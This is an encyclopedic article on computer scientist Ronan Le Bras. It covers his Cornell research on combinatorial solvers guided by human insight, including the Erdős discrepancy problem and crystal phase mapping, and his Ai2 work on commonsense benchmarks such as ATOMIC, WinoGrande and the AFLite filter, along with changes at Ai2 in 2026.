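# Ronan Le Bras: Career and Main Works

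## Education, posts, collaborators and honors

Ronan Le Bras is a computer scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, formerly written AI2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. There he mainly studies commonsense reasoning, the everyday inferences about people, objects and events that texts leave unsaid. His 2016 doctorate from Cornell University was in a different field, solving hard combinatorial problems. His publication list has about eighty papers, all coauthored. Many are about language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what words come next. Several introduce benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems.

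Some citation sites mix Le Bras's papers with seismology papers by a namesake at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the Ai2 researcher separately, as *Ronan Le Bras 0001*.

### Montréal and Cornell

Le Bras took the French preparatory classes in mathematics and physics, then earned a bachelor's in software engineering and a master's in computer engineering at Polytechnique Montréal. His master's thesis covered search heuristics for constraint satisfaction problems, which involve finding values for a set of variables that meet every stated condition, as in Sudoku. According to his own page, the thesis was nominated for the university's best of 2010.

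A solver typically attacks such a problem by giving one variable a value, working out what follows, and backing up when it reaches a contradiction. The heuristic is the rule that picks the next variable and the value to try. Suppose three variables x, y and z must hold the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in some order, with x smaller than y. There are three solutions, and x is 1 in two of them, so a solver given these proportions would try x = 1 first. Nobody can count the solutions to a problem of realistic size in advance, so the thesis used probabilistic message passing to estimate the proportions. In this method, variables and conditions repeatedly exchange provisional probabilities, and the solver uses the resulting estimates to choose the next variable and value.

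His first paper, from 2009, came out of the same work. Le Bras, Alessandro Zanarini and Gilles Pesant extended an existing message-passing method with new rules for updating the estimates. Some rules apply to each constraint separately and remove values that cannot satisfy it. In the small example, they remove x = 3 immediately because no value is left for y. Other rules apply to the whole problem at once. Le Bras and his coauthors found the improved method competitive with the best heuristics of the time.

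At Cornell, Le Bras moved from studying how solvers work internally to studying what people could add to them. His thesis was titled *Leveraging Human Insights into Problem Structure for Scientific Discovery*. He was head teaching assistant for a course on the analysis of algorithms and won a teaching assistant's award for one on artificial intelligence.

His main collaborators in these years were the Cornell computer scientists Carla Gomes and Bart Selman. Gomes co-authored eighteen of the papers Le Bras lists, and Selman eleven. Much of the work was in computational sustainability, which applies computing methods to environmental, economic and social problems of sustainable development. It brought in people from other fields, including the materials researchers Robert B. van Dover and John Gregoire, who each co-authored more than one of the papers.

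Le Bras and Gomes continued to work together after the doctorate. In 2020 they co-wrote an economics paper about remote workers in Kenya, with Nathaniel Jensen as lead author. In a field experiment, Jensen and colleagues made monitoring more visible without changing the workers' pay or the monitoring technology. The workers then did better on parts of the job they were not directly paid for.

### Ai2 and the Mosaic team

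Neither Le Bras nor Ai2 gives dates for his posts at the institute, so his start there can only be estimated from his papers. The first Ai2 paper on his list appeared in 2017, a year after his doctorate, and described a system for answering mathematics questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Mark Hopkins led it, and Le Bras was fourth of six authors. Le Bras gives his title as "Senior Research Scientist" on his own page, while AI2's *Ronan Le Bras*, an older biography with papers up to 2020, has "research scientist", which suggests that he was promoted in between.

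The biographies also show a change in his research interests. One AI2 staff page lists his interests as combinatorial optimization, reasoning, machine learning and human computation, which fairly describes his work at Cornell. The biography with papers up to 2020 lists commonsense reasoning through natural language understanding before all of these.

A large investment in the topic lay behind the change. In February 2018 Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who had founded Ai2 in 2014, committed $125 million to the institute over three years. The money also launched Project Alexandria, a research program meant to give machines common sense. Ai2 chose Yejin Choi, a specialist in language processing at the University of Washington, to lead the project. She built a team at Ai2 called Mosaic, which the institute's site describes as "building machines with commonsense intelligence". The American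 Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Yejin Choi* describes her as a senior research manager overseeing Mosaic.

In its February newsletter, AI2 (2020) credited the prize-winning WinoGrande, a benchmark of commonsense questions about pronouns, to researchers from the Mosaic team. Le Bras is its second author, which places him on that team. The University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2020), also introduced him, Keisuke Sakaguchi and Chandra Bhagavatula as Choi's colleagues at AI2. He had probably joined her well before then, because their first joint paper, on a collection of everyday if-then knowledge called ATOMIC, appeared at a conference in January 2019 and work on it must have begun by 2018.

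From then on, Choi co-authored nearly all of Le Bras's papers. Excluding one paper with about 450 authors, she co-authored 51 of the papers he lists. Bhagavatula co-authored 22. Sakaguchi and Maarten Sap, who works on social reasoning and bias in language models, co-authored 11 each.

Le Bras is first author of eleven papers: one from Montréal, nine from Cornell and one from Ai2, a 2020 study of how to filter accidental clues out of datasets. In this field the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is usually the senior researcher, while the positions between are harder to interpret. At Ai2 he has mostly contributed to projects that others led, often doctoral students or younger colleagues of Choi, so it is difficult to say which ideas in the later papers are his.

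### Honors

The same caution applies to the seven research honors below. All went to papers, and he is not the first author of any of them.

| Year | Paper | Venue | Honor | Place among authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | ClouDiA | Very Large Data Bases (VLDB) | Best Paper Award | 2nd of 5 |
| 2017 | Phase-Mapper | Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence (IAAI) | Deployed Application Award | 3rd of 11 |
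| 2020 | WinoGrande | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | Outstanding Paper Award | 2nd of 4 |
| 2022 | NeuroLogic A*esque | North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL) | Best new method paper | 7th of 12 |
| 2023 | NLPositionality | Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) | Outstanding Paper Award | 3rd of 5 |
| 2023 | SODA | Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) | Outstanding Paper Award | 8th of 12 |
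| 2024 | BIG-bench | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) | Finalist for Outstanding Certification | One of about 450 |

WinoGrande's award is the most prominent of these and the easiest to confirm. AAAI lists the paper as the only Outstanding Paper in the main track in 2020. According to Le Bras, the conference had accepted 1,591 papers.

At Cornell, Le Bras also worked on cloud computing. A company that rents computers in a public cloud gets machines scattered around a data center, and some pairs of them exchange messages much faster than others. Tao Zou, Le Bras and colleagues wrote ClouDiA, a program that measures these delays and uses constraint programming and a related optimization technique to decide which part of an application should run on which machine. In tests on Amazon's cloud, it cut running or response times by 15 to 55 percent without any change to the applications.

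The 2013 VLDB conference accepted 127 of 559 submitted research papers, and a committee then selected the best. ClouDiA was one of four that later appeared in extended form in the conference's journal. Le Bras calls the honor a Best Paper Award, which doesn't necessarily mean ClouDiA was the only winner, since VLDB gave five such awards the following year.

Phase-Mapper, a system that helps materials scientists work out crystal structures from X-ray data, won an award that goes by three names. It is called the "Deployed Application Award" in CompSustNet's *Awards for Computational Sustainability Papers at AAAI-17 and IAAI-17* (2017), the "Innovative Application Paper Award" by Le Bras, and the "Best paper award" by AI2. The table follows CompSustNet, a research network for computational sustainability, because its announcement dates from the month after the conference. "Best paper" is probably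 an overstatement. According to AAAI's *The Twenty-Ninth Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2017), the track for systems already in use had only two papers that year, and the other was about online recruiting. Phase-Mapper stood out because laboratory scientists were using it.

A smaller discrepancy concerns the award for NeuroLogic A*esque, a method for making a language model's output meet set conditions. Le Bras describes it as a Best Paper Award, given to one out of 442 accepted papers. According to NAACL's *Best papers* (2022), the committee gave best paper awards to five papers, by category, and NeuroLogic A*esque won for best new method.

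Le Bras is the source for the names and numbers of the remaining honors. NLPositionality, a study of whose views datasets and models reflect, was one of 39 outstanding papers among the 1,074 accepted at ACL. SODA was one of 26 outstanding papers at EMNLP, but that was among 4,909 submitted, so the two ratios are not comparable. To build SODA, Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues took statements from a database of social common sense and had a large language model from OpenAI turn them into 1.5 million conversations. People who rated the results found them more consistent and more natural than conversations in earlier collections written by humans.

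BIG-bench is a collection of 204 tasks that researchers at 132 institutions contributed to find out what language models could not yet do. The journal TMLR named two winners of its certification and made BIG-bench one of three finalists. This hardly counts as a personal distinction for Le Bras, since the paper lists its many authors alphabetically by first name and the order doesn't show what each of them did.

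### Changes at Ai2 in 2026

Choi has left Ai2, the institute where Le Bras did most of this work. On March 12, 2026, Ai2 announced the departure of its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, who had led it since July 2023. Later that month, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*, Microsoft hired Farhadi, the research leaders Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, and the former chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht. They were to join the Superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI.

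Money was a large part of the reason. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, said that a nonprofit had great difficulty competing with technology giants to build the largest models. Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on Allen's instructions. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its general annual grant with proposal-based funding, and that they expected it to favor practical uses of AI over building open models. The fund said that Ai2's work and mission remained the same and that it was still developing its strategies.

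By May at least ten former Ai2 people, including the core of the group behind its open language model, OLMo, were at Microsoft, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*. Two of them have written papers with Le Bras. Hajishirzi co-wrote five besides BIG-bench, and Luca Soldaini co-wrote a 2025 paper about training open models. Other colleagues of his stayed at Ai2. Peter Clark, who co-wrote three papers with him, became interim chief executive, and in May the board was still looking for a permanent one. Noah Smith, who co-wrote ten, leads a five-year, $152 million project to build open AI models for science, with money from the National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia.

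Le Bras lists Ai2 as his employer on his own page, and his publication list there extends to a 2026 paper. Choi and Clark are co-authors of that paper, which tests whether language models can use the information they have about other people's beliefs. Le Bras is not among the ten people GeekWire names, but its count was "at least" ten, so his absence alone would not settle where he works.

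## Doctoral research at Cornell: solvers guided by human insight

The title of Le Bras's thesis refers to "human insights into problem structure", and that idea recurs throughout his Cornell papers. In the worst case, the time a solver needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem, but solvers can handle practical problems with millions of variables because these usually have hidden structure that rules out most of the possibilities. Le Bras and his coauthors had people look for that structure, often in pictures, and gave what they found to the solver as extra conditions.

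### From small solutions to general rules

The simplest way to pass on such an insight is streamlining, which Carla Gomes and Meinolf Sellmann introduced in 2004. It adds guessed conditions to a search so that the search covers only solutions with a regular structure. If the guess is good, the solver has far fewer possibilities to check. The conditions do not follow from the problem, so a failed search does not prove that the problem has no solution.

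In *From Streamlined Combinatorial Search to Efficient Constructive Procedures*, Le Bras, Gomes and Selman (2012) applied this technique repeatedly. The solver first generates solutions for small sizes. A person looks for a regularity in them, and the solver then searches for larger solutions that share it. If it finds none, the regularity was probably an accident, and the person looks for another. Any larger solutions it finds often show new regularities, which the person adds to the search conditions. The aim is a set of conditions complete enough to serve as a procedure for constructing solutions of any size.

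They used the loop on spatially balanced Latin squares, which researchers use to lay out field trials. A Latin square of order N is an N × N grid in which each of N symbols appears once in every row and once in every column. The symbols might stand for fertilizers and the cells for plots of land. To check the balance, take two symbols, count how many columns apart they are in each row, and add up the counts. The total must be the same for every pair, so that no two fertilizers are closer neighbors overall than any others. Here is a balanced square of order 3:

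| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |

Symbols 1 and 2 are one, two and one columns apart, which makes 4, and the other two pairs also total 4.

Larger squares are hard to find by search. The method in *Streamlining Local Search for Spatially Balanced Latin Squares* reached order 35, while earlier ones had stopped at 18, but each order still needed its own search. Le Bras and colleagues found two constructions that give a balanced square of every order N for which 2N + 1 is prime. A rule of this kind fills the cell in row i and column j using the remainder when i × j is divided by 2N + 1. If the remainder is at most N, it goes in the cell; otherwise, the cell gets 2N + 1 minus the remainder. With N = 3, this produces the square above. Balanced squares can also exist when 2N + 1 is not prime, as with order 12, where it is 25.

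A year later, in *Double-Wheel Graphs Are Graceful*, Le Bras, Gomes and Selman (2013) recorded each turn of the loop on a different problem. A double wheel is a network of two rings, each with N points, and a hub joined to every point on both, which makes 4N links. Each point must get a different whole number from 0 to 4N so that the differences between linked points are the numbers from 1 to 4N, each occurring once. Other researchers had conjectured that this is possible for every N from 4 up, but the largest known solution had N = 24. The solver had 60 seconds for each set of conditions.

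| Conditions added to the search | Largest N solved |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Inner ring all odd | 11 |
| Hub is 0 | 18 |
| Hub is 0, inner ring all odd | 19 |
| The same, with numbers rising by 2 at every other point of the inner ring | No solution |
| Hub is 0, inner ring mostly odd, same rising numbers | 21 |
| The same, with falling numbers on the inner ring too | 22 |
| The same, with rising numbers on the outer ring | 23 |
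| The same, with falling numbers on the outer ring too | 38 |

The failure in the middle was useful because fixing it meant weakening an earlier guess from "all odd" to "mostly odd". The three researchers used the final pattern to write formulas for every N from 4 up, and they proved the even case in full. The regularities also explain why the formulas work. With 0 at the hub, the difference across each spoke equals the number at its outer end, so odd numbers on the rings produce most of the odd differences. Neighboring odd numbers on a ring differ by an even number, which produces most of the remaining differences.

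Finding good streamliners by hand takes expertise and a lot of trial and error. In *Balancing Latin Rectangles with LLM-Generated Streamliners*, Voboril, Peruvemba Ramaswamy and Szeider (2025) used large language models to generate them instead. They worked on a problem that Mateo Díaz, Le Bras and Gomes had posed in 2017, which was to make grids with fewer rows than columns as balanced as possible, since perfect balance is unachievable. A language model proposed five conditions at a time, a solver tried each for a few minutes, and the program built on the ones that helped. This improved the best known result for 32 of 44 sizes. The method produced individual grids, though, whereas the 2012 result was a rule for all sizes.

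### The Erdős discrepancy problem

Streamlining also helped Le Bras with a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős raised in the 1930s. It concerns sequences in which every term is +1 or −1. You can choose any step d and add up the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on, stopping wherever you like. The discrepancy of the sequence is the largest total you can reach this way, ignoring its sign. Erdős conjectured that no infinite sequence of this kind has a bounded discrepancy.

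For a bound of 1, a proof by hand is possible, and Konev and Lisitsa (2014), in *Computer-Aided Proof of Erdős Discrepancy Properties*, give one. It shows that 12 terms are already too many. The sum of an even number of +1s and −1s is even, so if it has to stay within 1 it must be 0. Along any step, then, the terms cancel in successive pairs. Suppose x₁ = +1. (If it is −1, reverse every sign below.)

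- Along step 1, x₁ and x₂ cancel, so x₂ = −1.
- Along step 2, x₂ and x₄ cancel, so x₄ = +1.
- Along step 1, x₃ and x₄ cancel, so x₃ = −1.
- Along step 3, x₃ and x₆ cancel, so x₆ = +1.
- Along step 1, x₅ and x₆ cancel, so x₅ = −1.
- Along step 5, x₅ and x₁₀ cancel, so x₁₀ = +1.
- Along step 1, x₉ and x₁₀ cancel, so x₉ = −1.

Along step 6, x₁₂ must cancel x₆, so it must be −1. Along step 3, the terms are x₃, x₆, x₉ and x₁₂, so x₁₂ must also cancel x₉, which requires it to be +1, a contradiction.

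For a bound of 2, the argument is far too long to do by hand, so Konev and Lisitsa used a SAT solver, a program that finds true/false values satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exist. They represented each term of the sequence as a true/false variable and used further variables to track the running totals. They proved that the longest sequence of discrepancy 2 has 1,160 terms.

A bound of 3 was harder still. In *On the Erdős Discrepancy Problem*, Le Bras, Gomes and Selman (2014) needed about nine days of computing to find a sequence of 13,900 terms. They noticed that long sequences of discrepancy 2 tended to be multiplicative, meaning the term at position a × b is the product of the terms at a and b. When they required this of part of the sequence, the solver reached 31,500 terms in about 14 hours.

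They then studied completely multiplicative sequences, where the property holds for all a and b. Erdős had made the same conjecture about these sequences, which are much easier to search because the terms at prime positions determine all the others. The terms along step d are x_d times x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, so their sum has the same size as the sum of the same number of terms from the start of the sequence. The solver has to check only step 1.

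Le Bras and colleagues also had to guess how the sequence begins. They made it start like the improved Walters sequence, a known sequence whose discrepancy grows slowly. That sequence has +1 at positions that leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, and −1 at those that leave remainder 2. At a multiple of 3, its term is the negative of the term at a third of that position. By itself, the improved Walters sequence stays within discrepancy 3 for only 819 terms. When they fixed the first 800 terms this way and left the rest open, the solver reached 108,000 terms. When they fixed only 730, it reached 127,645 in about 75 minutes.

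A completely multiplicative sequence with discrepancy 3 can have at most 127,645 terms. Streamlining can't help prove this limit, because the guessed conditions might exclude a longer sequence. Without them, the solver took about 60 hours to rule out a sequence of 127,646 terms. Its proof was 335 gigabytes, too large for the proof-checking programs of the time.

Konev and Lisitsa proved the same bound in about 2 gigabytes, close to the size of their proof for discrepancy 2, which an independent program had checked. The result therefore doesn't depend on the larger file. It is less clear who was first. Konev and Lisitsa posted their paper in May 2014, two months before Le Bras and colleagues posted theirs, but the Cornell group had submitted its paper to a conference on April 14. Konev and Lisitsa also found a sequence of 130,000 terms by dropping the multiplicative condition near its end,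 so 127,645 is not the limit for sequences in general.

Le Bras and colleagues also found a way to make any such sequence nine times as long while raising its discrepancy by at most 1. The new sequence repeats the signs + − − + − + + −, with the next term of the old sequence after each repetition. Along any step, the repeated signs between one old term and the next add up to zero, and their running total always stays between −1 and 1. This gives a sequence of 1,148,805 terms with discrepancy 4. With sequences that long, the three suspected that higher bounds would need a mathematical argument instead of a search. In 2015, Terence Tao found such an argument and proved the conjecture for every bound.

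### Crystal structures and crowd workers

The National Science Foundation funded much of Le Bras's work in computational sustainability through a large grant for that field. New materials matter to the field because better fuel cells and solar devices depend on them. Analyzing measurements is often the slow part of finding such materials.

Materials scientists can make many slightly different samples at once by laying down a thin film in which the proportions of three metals vary gradually from place to place. They then send X-rays through each sample and record how strongly it scatters them at each angle. Each crystal structure, or phase, produces peaks at its own set of angles, and one sample may contain several phases. Phase mapping means recovering the few basic patterns from the mixed ones and finding out which samples contain which phases.

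Physical rules limit the possible answers. In a system of three metals at equilibrium, no sample contains more than three phases. All the peaks of one phase must appear in the same samples, and they shift together as the proportions change. In 2011, Le Bras and colleagues put rules like these into a constraint model, but it became too slow when the measurements were noisy.

They then turned to backdoors, a feature of many hard problems. A backdoor is a small set of variables whose values, once set, let a solver quickly work out all the others. Filling in a few well-chosen cells of a Sudoku can have this effect. In many practical problems a few percent of the variables are enough, but they are not known in advance. In 2013, Le Bras, Bernstein and colleagues proposed in *Crowdsourcing Backdoor Identification for Combinatorial Optimization* that people could find them by eye.

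In *A Human Computation Framework for Boosting Combinatorial Solvers*, Le Bras, Xue and colleagues (2014) tested a full version of the idea on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing marketplace. They lined up samples whose proportions change steadily and drew their X-ray patterns as one colored image, so each peak became a vertical streak across neighboring samples. The workers needed no knowledge of materials. After a 40-minute tutorial and test, they marked streaks that started, shifted and faded together, and left out any they were unsure of. Twenty-five people did 660 of these tasks, each given to five workers.

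A program then merged the answers. Suppose one worker marks peaks 1, 2 and 3 in samples a, b and c, and another marks peaks 2, 3 and 5 in samples a and d. They agree on peaks 2 and 3 in sample a, so the program creates a candidate phase with those two peaks across all four samples. It picks the combination of candidates that explains the most peaks and passes it to the solver as fixed conditions. If the conditions contradict each other or the physical rules, the solver identifies a group of candidates responsible for the conflict. The program drops one of them, or more if necessary, and tries again.

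The authors report that the workers' help sped up the solver more than tenfold. They tested it on eight artificial datasets modeled on a real system, so that they would know the right answers. Based on their running times, the speed-up ranged from about 4 to 47 times and was more than tenfold on five of the eight datasets. On the dataset with the largest speed-up, the solver took 13 hours alone and about 17 minutes with the workers' help. The speed-up was smallest on the two datasets in which one phase had peaks so faint that few workers marked it.

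The running times leave out the human work. Each task took about 15 seconds, and the largest dataset had 172 tasks, so five workers per task add up to more than three and a half hours of labor. That is still worthwhile compared with 13 hours of computing, especially since the workers can work in parallel. Human help makes no sense for the smallest dataset, which the solver finished in 79 seconds on its own.

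Phase-Mapper, the system that Xue, Le Bras and colleagues later built for laboratories, takes its human input from materials scientists instead of a crowd. Its solver, AgileFD, treats each measured pattern as a sum of a few basic patterns in varying amounts and allows the peaks of each basic pattern to shift. It can also enforce the limit on the number of phases. A scientist reviews the result, corrects what seems wrong and runs the solver again with the corrections as conditions or as a starting point.

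The Joint Center for Artificial Photosynthesis, a US Department of Energy research center, used it to process thousands of X-ray patterns. The analysis separated eight phases in oxides of vanadium, manganese and niobium, which nobody had mapped before. The scientists combined the resulting map with measurements of how the samples absorb light and found a new family of materials that absorb sunlight. This is the clearest case in Le Bras's Cornell work of a method leading to a discovery outside computer science. In *Knowledge-Centric AI for Scientific Discovery*, Gomes (2026) still argues for the underlying approach of combining learning from data with known scientific principles and constraints.

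### Corridors for wolverine and lynx

In 2013 Le Bras also led a study of land conservation, with coauthors including Gomes, Bistra Dilkina and the wildlife researchers Kevin McKelvey and Michael Schwartz. Roads, building and climate change break up the habitat of wide-ranging animals, so conservation planners try to protect land that connects the remaining pieces. Earlier methods looked for a connected network of reserves, but such a network can depend on a single strip of land, where a new road or a fire would cut it in two.

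Le Bras and his coauthors therefore required several separate routes between each pair of habitat areas. They treated the landscape as a network of land parcels, each with a price. A plan must stay within a fixed budget and provide a set number of disjoint paths, meaning routes between the same two areas that share no parcel along the way. The goal is to find the plan that meets both conditions and whose routes serve the animals best.

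Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. Suppose three separate corridors could link two areas, at 3, 4 and 6 million dollars, and the most expensive is the easiest for animals to cross. With a budget of 8 million and a single route required, a planner would buy the most expensive one. If the animals need two routes, the planner can afford only the two cheaper ones, so the network is more secure but harder for animals to cross. With thousands of parcels and two species that need different terrain, there are too many options to compare by hand.

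The team developed two ways to solve the problem. One translates it into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A standard solver can then prove that a plan is the best possible. The other, a local search, starts from one plan and repeatedly changes parts of it to look for improvements. It works better on large landscapes but does not guarantee how close its plan is to the best one. Le Bras and his coauthors compared the two methods on artificial landscapes and then applied them to wolverine and lynx habitat in the Rocky Mountains of Montana.

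## From constraint solving to tests of common sense

### Euclid and ATOMIC

Le Bras's first paper at Ai2, *Beyond Sentential Semantic Parsing* (Hopkins, Petrescu-Prahova and colleagues, 2017), described Euclid, a system that still relied on a constraint solver to answer SAT mathematics questions. One question gives the equation 3x + y = 15, where x and y are positive integers, and asks for the difference between the largest possible y and the smallest possible x. The answer is 12 − 1 = 11, but neither 12 nor 1 appears in the question. Euclid parsed the sentences with about 550 handwritten rules, turned the result into constraints such as x > 0, and passed these to Z3, a widely used solver.

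Many sentences can be parsed in more than one way. Euclid kept all the readings it found, then dropped those that did not lead to consistent constraints. On one set of practice questions, this cut the average number of readings from 7.5 to 2.4.

The system did best on algebra questions with a limited mathematical vocabulary, which make up about 45 percent of the test. On official practice exams, it answered 43 percent of these correctly, and 91 percent of the answers it gave were right. Its performance on the whole mathematics test was equivalent to a score of about 350 out of 800, compared with 200 for random guessing. In a sample of 50 failures, half were questions the rules could not parse. Hopkins and colleagues concluded that they could not keep writing new rules for every kind of question. They also noted that story problems require assumptions the text does not state.

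Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) built *ATOMIC*, a collection of 877,108 if-then inferences about some 24,000 everyday events. They paid crowd workers to write the inferences because people rarely write down what everyone knows. The nine types of inference cover causes, effects, feelings and character. If X compliments Y, for example, X probably wanted to be nice, Y will feel flattered and may return the compliment, and X will seem caring.

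These inferences are only likely to hold, whereas a solver's constraints must be satisfied. Other workers judged 86 percent of a sample valid. Sap and colleagues also trained neural networks on the collection to write inferences about new events. People accepted about 48 percent of the best network's inferences, so it had learned some of this knowledge but was far less reliable than the workers.

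### WinoGrande and its pronoun puzzles

The best-known test of such knowledge at the time was the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 pronoun puzzles that experts published in 2011. One reads, "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Every puzzle is paired with another that has almost the same words and the opposite answer, so a model that always picks the trophy gets one of these two wrong.

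By 2019, language models were scoring around 90 percent on variants of the challenge. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) questioned whether this showed common sense, since the models could guess some answers from word associations. In one puzzle from a similar collection, lions ate zebras because "they" are predators, and the model must decide which animals "they" refers to. "Predators" is more often associated with lions than with zebras, so a model can pick the lions without working out who ate whom. Earlier research had found such associations in 13.5 percent of the original challenge, which was designed to avoid them.

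Crowd workers wrote the questions for WinoGrande. To keep them from repeating themselves, Sakaguchi and colleagues had each worker write a pair of twin questions around a word from a randomly chosen how-to article. This produced 77,000 questions. Three other workers checked each one, and about 53,000 passed. A question failed if the checkers got it wrong, found it ambiguous, or could answer it from the few words around the pronoun.

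These checks cannot catch a pattern that shows up only across thousands of questions. In one pair of puzzles, a monkey loved to play with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting in the first version and dull in the second. A model can get both right by matching "exciting" with the balls, because "loved" is also positive, and "dull" with the blocks, because "ignored" is also negative. Such a pattern is a dataset artifact, an accidental regularity that lets a model guess answers without the intended reasoning.

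### How AFLite finds artifacts

The WinoGrande team wrote an algorithm, AFLite, to remove questions with artifacts that people might not notice. The fullest account of it is in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* by Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020). The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a language model on a small sample of the dataset, then discard the sample. Use the model to turn each remaining example into a fixed vector, a list of numbers that represents it.
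2. Train a simple classifier on the vectors and answers of a random part of the examples, and have it guess the answers to the others.
3. Do this many times with different random parts. For WinoGrande the number was 64.
4. Score each example by how often the classifiers guessed it correctly when it was held out of their training.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, as long as they reach a set threshold. There is a limit on removals per round, which was 500 for WinoGrande.
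6. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining examples, until too few reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

Suppose an example is held out 20 times and the classifiers get it right 17 times. Its score is 17/20 = 0.85. With the threshold of 0.75 that the team used for WinoGrande, the example is removed, or left for a later round if 500 others score higher. If the classifiers had been right only 14 times, the score would be 0.70 and the example would stay.

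Ideally, the algorithm would keep the subset of the data on which the classifiers do worst, but there are far too many subsets to compare them all. Le Bras and colleagues showed that a dataset's predictability is the average of its examples' scores, so removing the highest-scoring examples in batches is a reasonable shortcut.

They also tested it on artificial data, where they knew which examples contained artifacts. The task was to tell apart points in concentric rings, which a straight-line classifier cannot do. They gave three quarters of the points extra features that revealed the answer. On the version with the widest gap between the rings, filtering lowered the straight-line classifier's score from 83.5 percent to 50.7 percent, close to chance. A more flexible classifier that could learn the rings themselves fell only from 97.0 to 90.7 percent.

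AFLite filtered WinoGrande down to 12,282 puzzles, and the team took the test questions from this set. The team released the removed puzzles as extra training material, bringing the whole collection to 43,972. The best model at launch was RoBERTa, a leading language model of the time, which scored 79.1 percent. People scored 94.0 percent, and guessing would score 50 percent.

RoBERTa's score depended heavily on the easier puzzles that AFLite had removed. It did no better than chance when trained only on the 9,248 filtered training puzzles, but reached 74.7 percent when trained on about 10,000 puzzles from the whole training set. These scores alone don't show whether the easier puzzles taught it something useful about pronouns or patterns that the filter had failed to remove from the test.

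### Harder tests and fairer tests

The 2020 paper applied AFLite to other well-known datasets, including SNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. RoBERTa could get 72 percent right on SNLI after seeing only the second sentence. AFLite removed an example in which a woman prepares to run on a treadmill and the second sentence says she is preparing to sleep on it. It kept one in which people throw tomatoes at each other and the second sentence describes this as a food fight.

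| Accuracy on SNLI | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The smaller training set explains little of RoBERTa's 30-point fall, because the model still scored 88.3 percent when the researchers removed the same number of examples at random. But people's scores also fell by about 10 points, so the filter removed some examples that were simply easy. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledged this limitation.

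A more basic objection is that AFLite filters a dataset against a particular model, which may make the test unfair to that model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 models and four datasets, two of which Le Bras had helped create. They used a version of AFLite that filters only the test questions. Stronger filtering models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the models changed depending on which one did the filtering. A model usually fell several places on a test it had been used to filter. The filter also tended to keep questions on which the human annotators had disagreed, some of which may be ambiguous or mislabeled.

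Some of the instability is to be expected, because when a test is so hard that every model scores between 35 and 45 percent, a handful of questions can change the order. The effect on the filtering model is more serious, and the SNLI results show signs of it. RoBERTa scored 62.6 percent on a test filtered with its own vectors, a fall of about 30 points, but 78.9 percent on a test filtered with a much weaker model, a fall of about 14. WinoGrande has the same weakness, because RoBERTa was both the filter and the best model at launch. Phang and colleagues recommended testing a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the model that filtered it.

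If the filter removes real artifacts, a model trained on filtered data should do better on tests from other sources, where the artifacts of SNLI don't help. Le Bras and his coauthors also checked this. They trained RoBERTa separately on all 550,000 SNLI examples, on 182,000 that AFLite had kept, and on a random 182,000, then tested it on HANS, which is designed to make models fail if they judge sentences by their shared words. On one part of HANS, RoBERTa scored 28.2 percent with the full data, 46.3 percent with the filtered data and 19.6 percent with the random sample. The filtered data also gave the highest scores on the other two parts.

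On most other language tests, the filtered and full data gave similar results, even though the filtered set was only a third of the size. The evidence from images is weaker. On a set of difficult photographs, an image classifier scored 10.4 percent after training on filtered data, compared with 8.5 percent for a random sample of the same size and 20.6 percent for the full data. The filtered examples were therefore more useful than random ones, but they did not make up for the loss of data.

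### What a WinoGrande score means now

Models closed most of WinoGrande's gap to human performance within a few years. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that a system called UNICORN had reached 91.2 percent, "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". It also argues that many of the filtered puzzles are not true Winograd schemas, partly because AFLite can remove a puzzle and leave its twin behind, which takes away the safeguard against one-sided guessing. About a third of the filtered puzzles lack a twin according to Sakaguchi and colleagues, and slightly more than half according to the 2022 paper.

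Researchers still use WinoGrande to evaluate new models. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), which was given a few examples first, and 83.7 percent for Google's Gemma 2 27B (2024). People score 94 percent, so the test has little room left to separate stronger models. The answers to the test puzzles are not public, so most researchers report results on the 1,267 validation puzzles. Those puzzles and their answers may be in a newer model's training data. A high score is therefore no longer good evidence of common sense, though a low one would still reveal a weakness.

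### Making a model's text obey conditions

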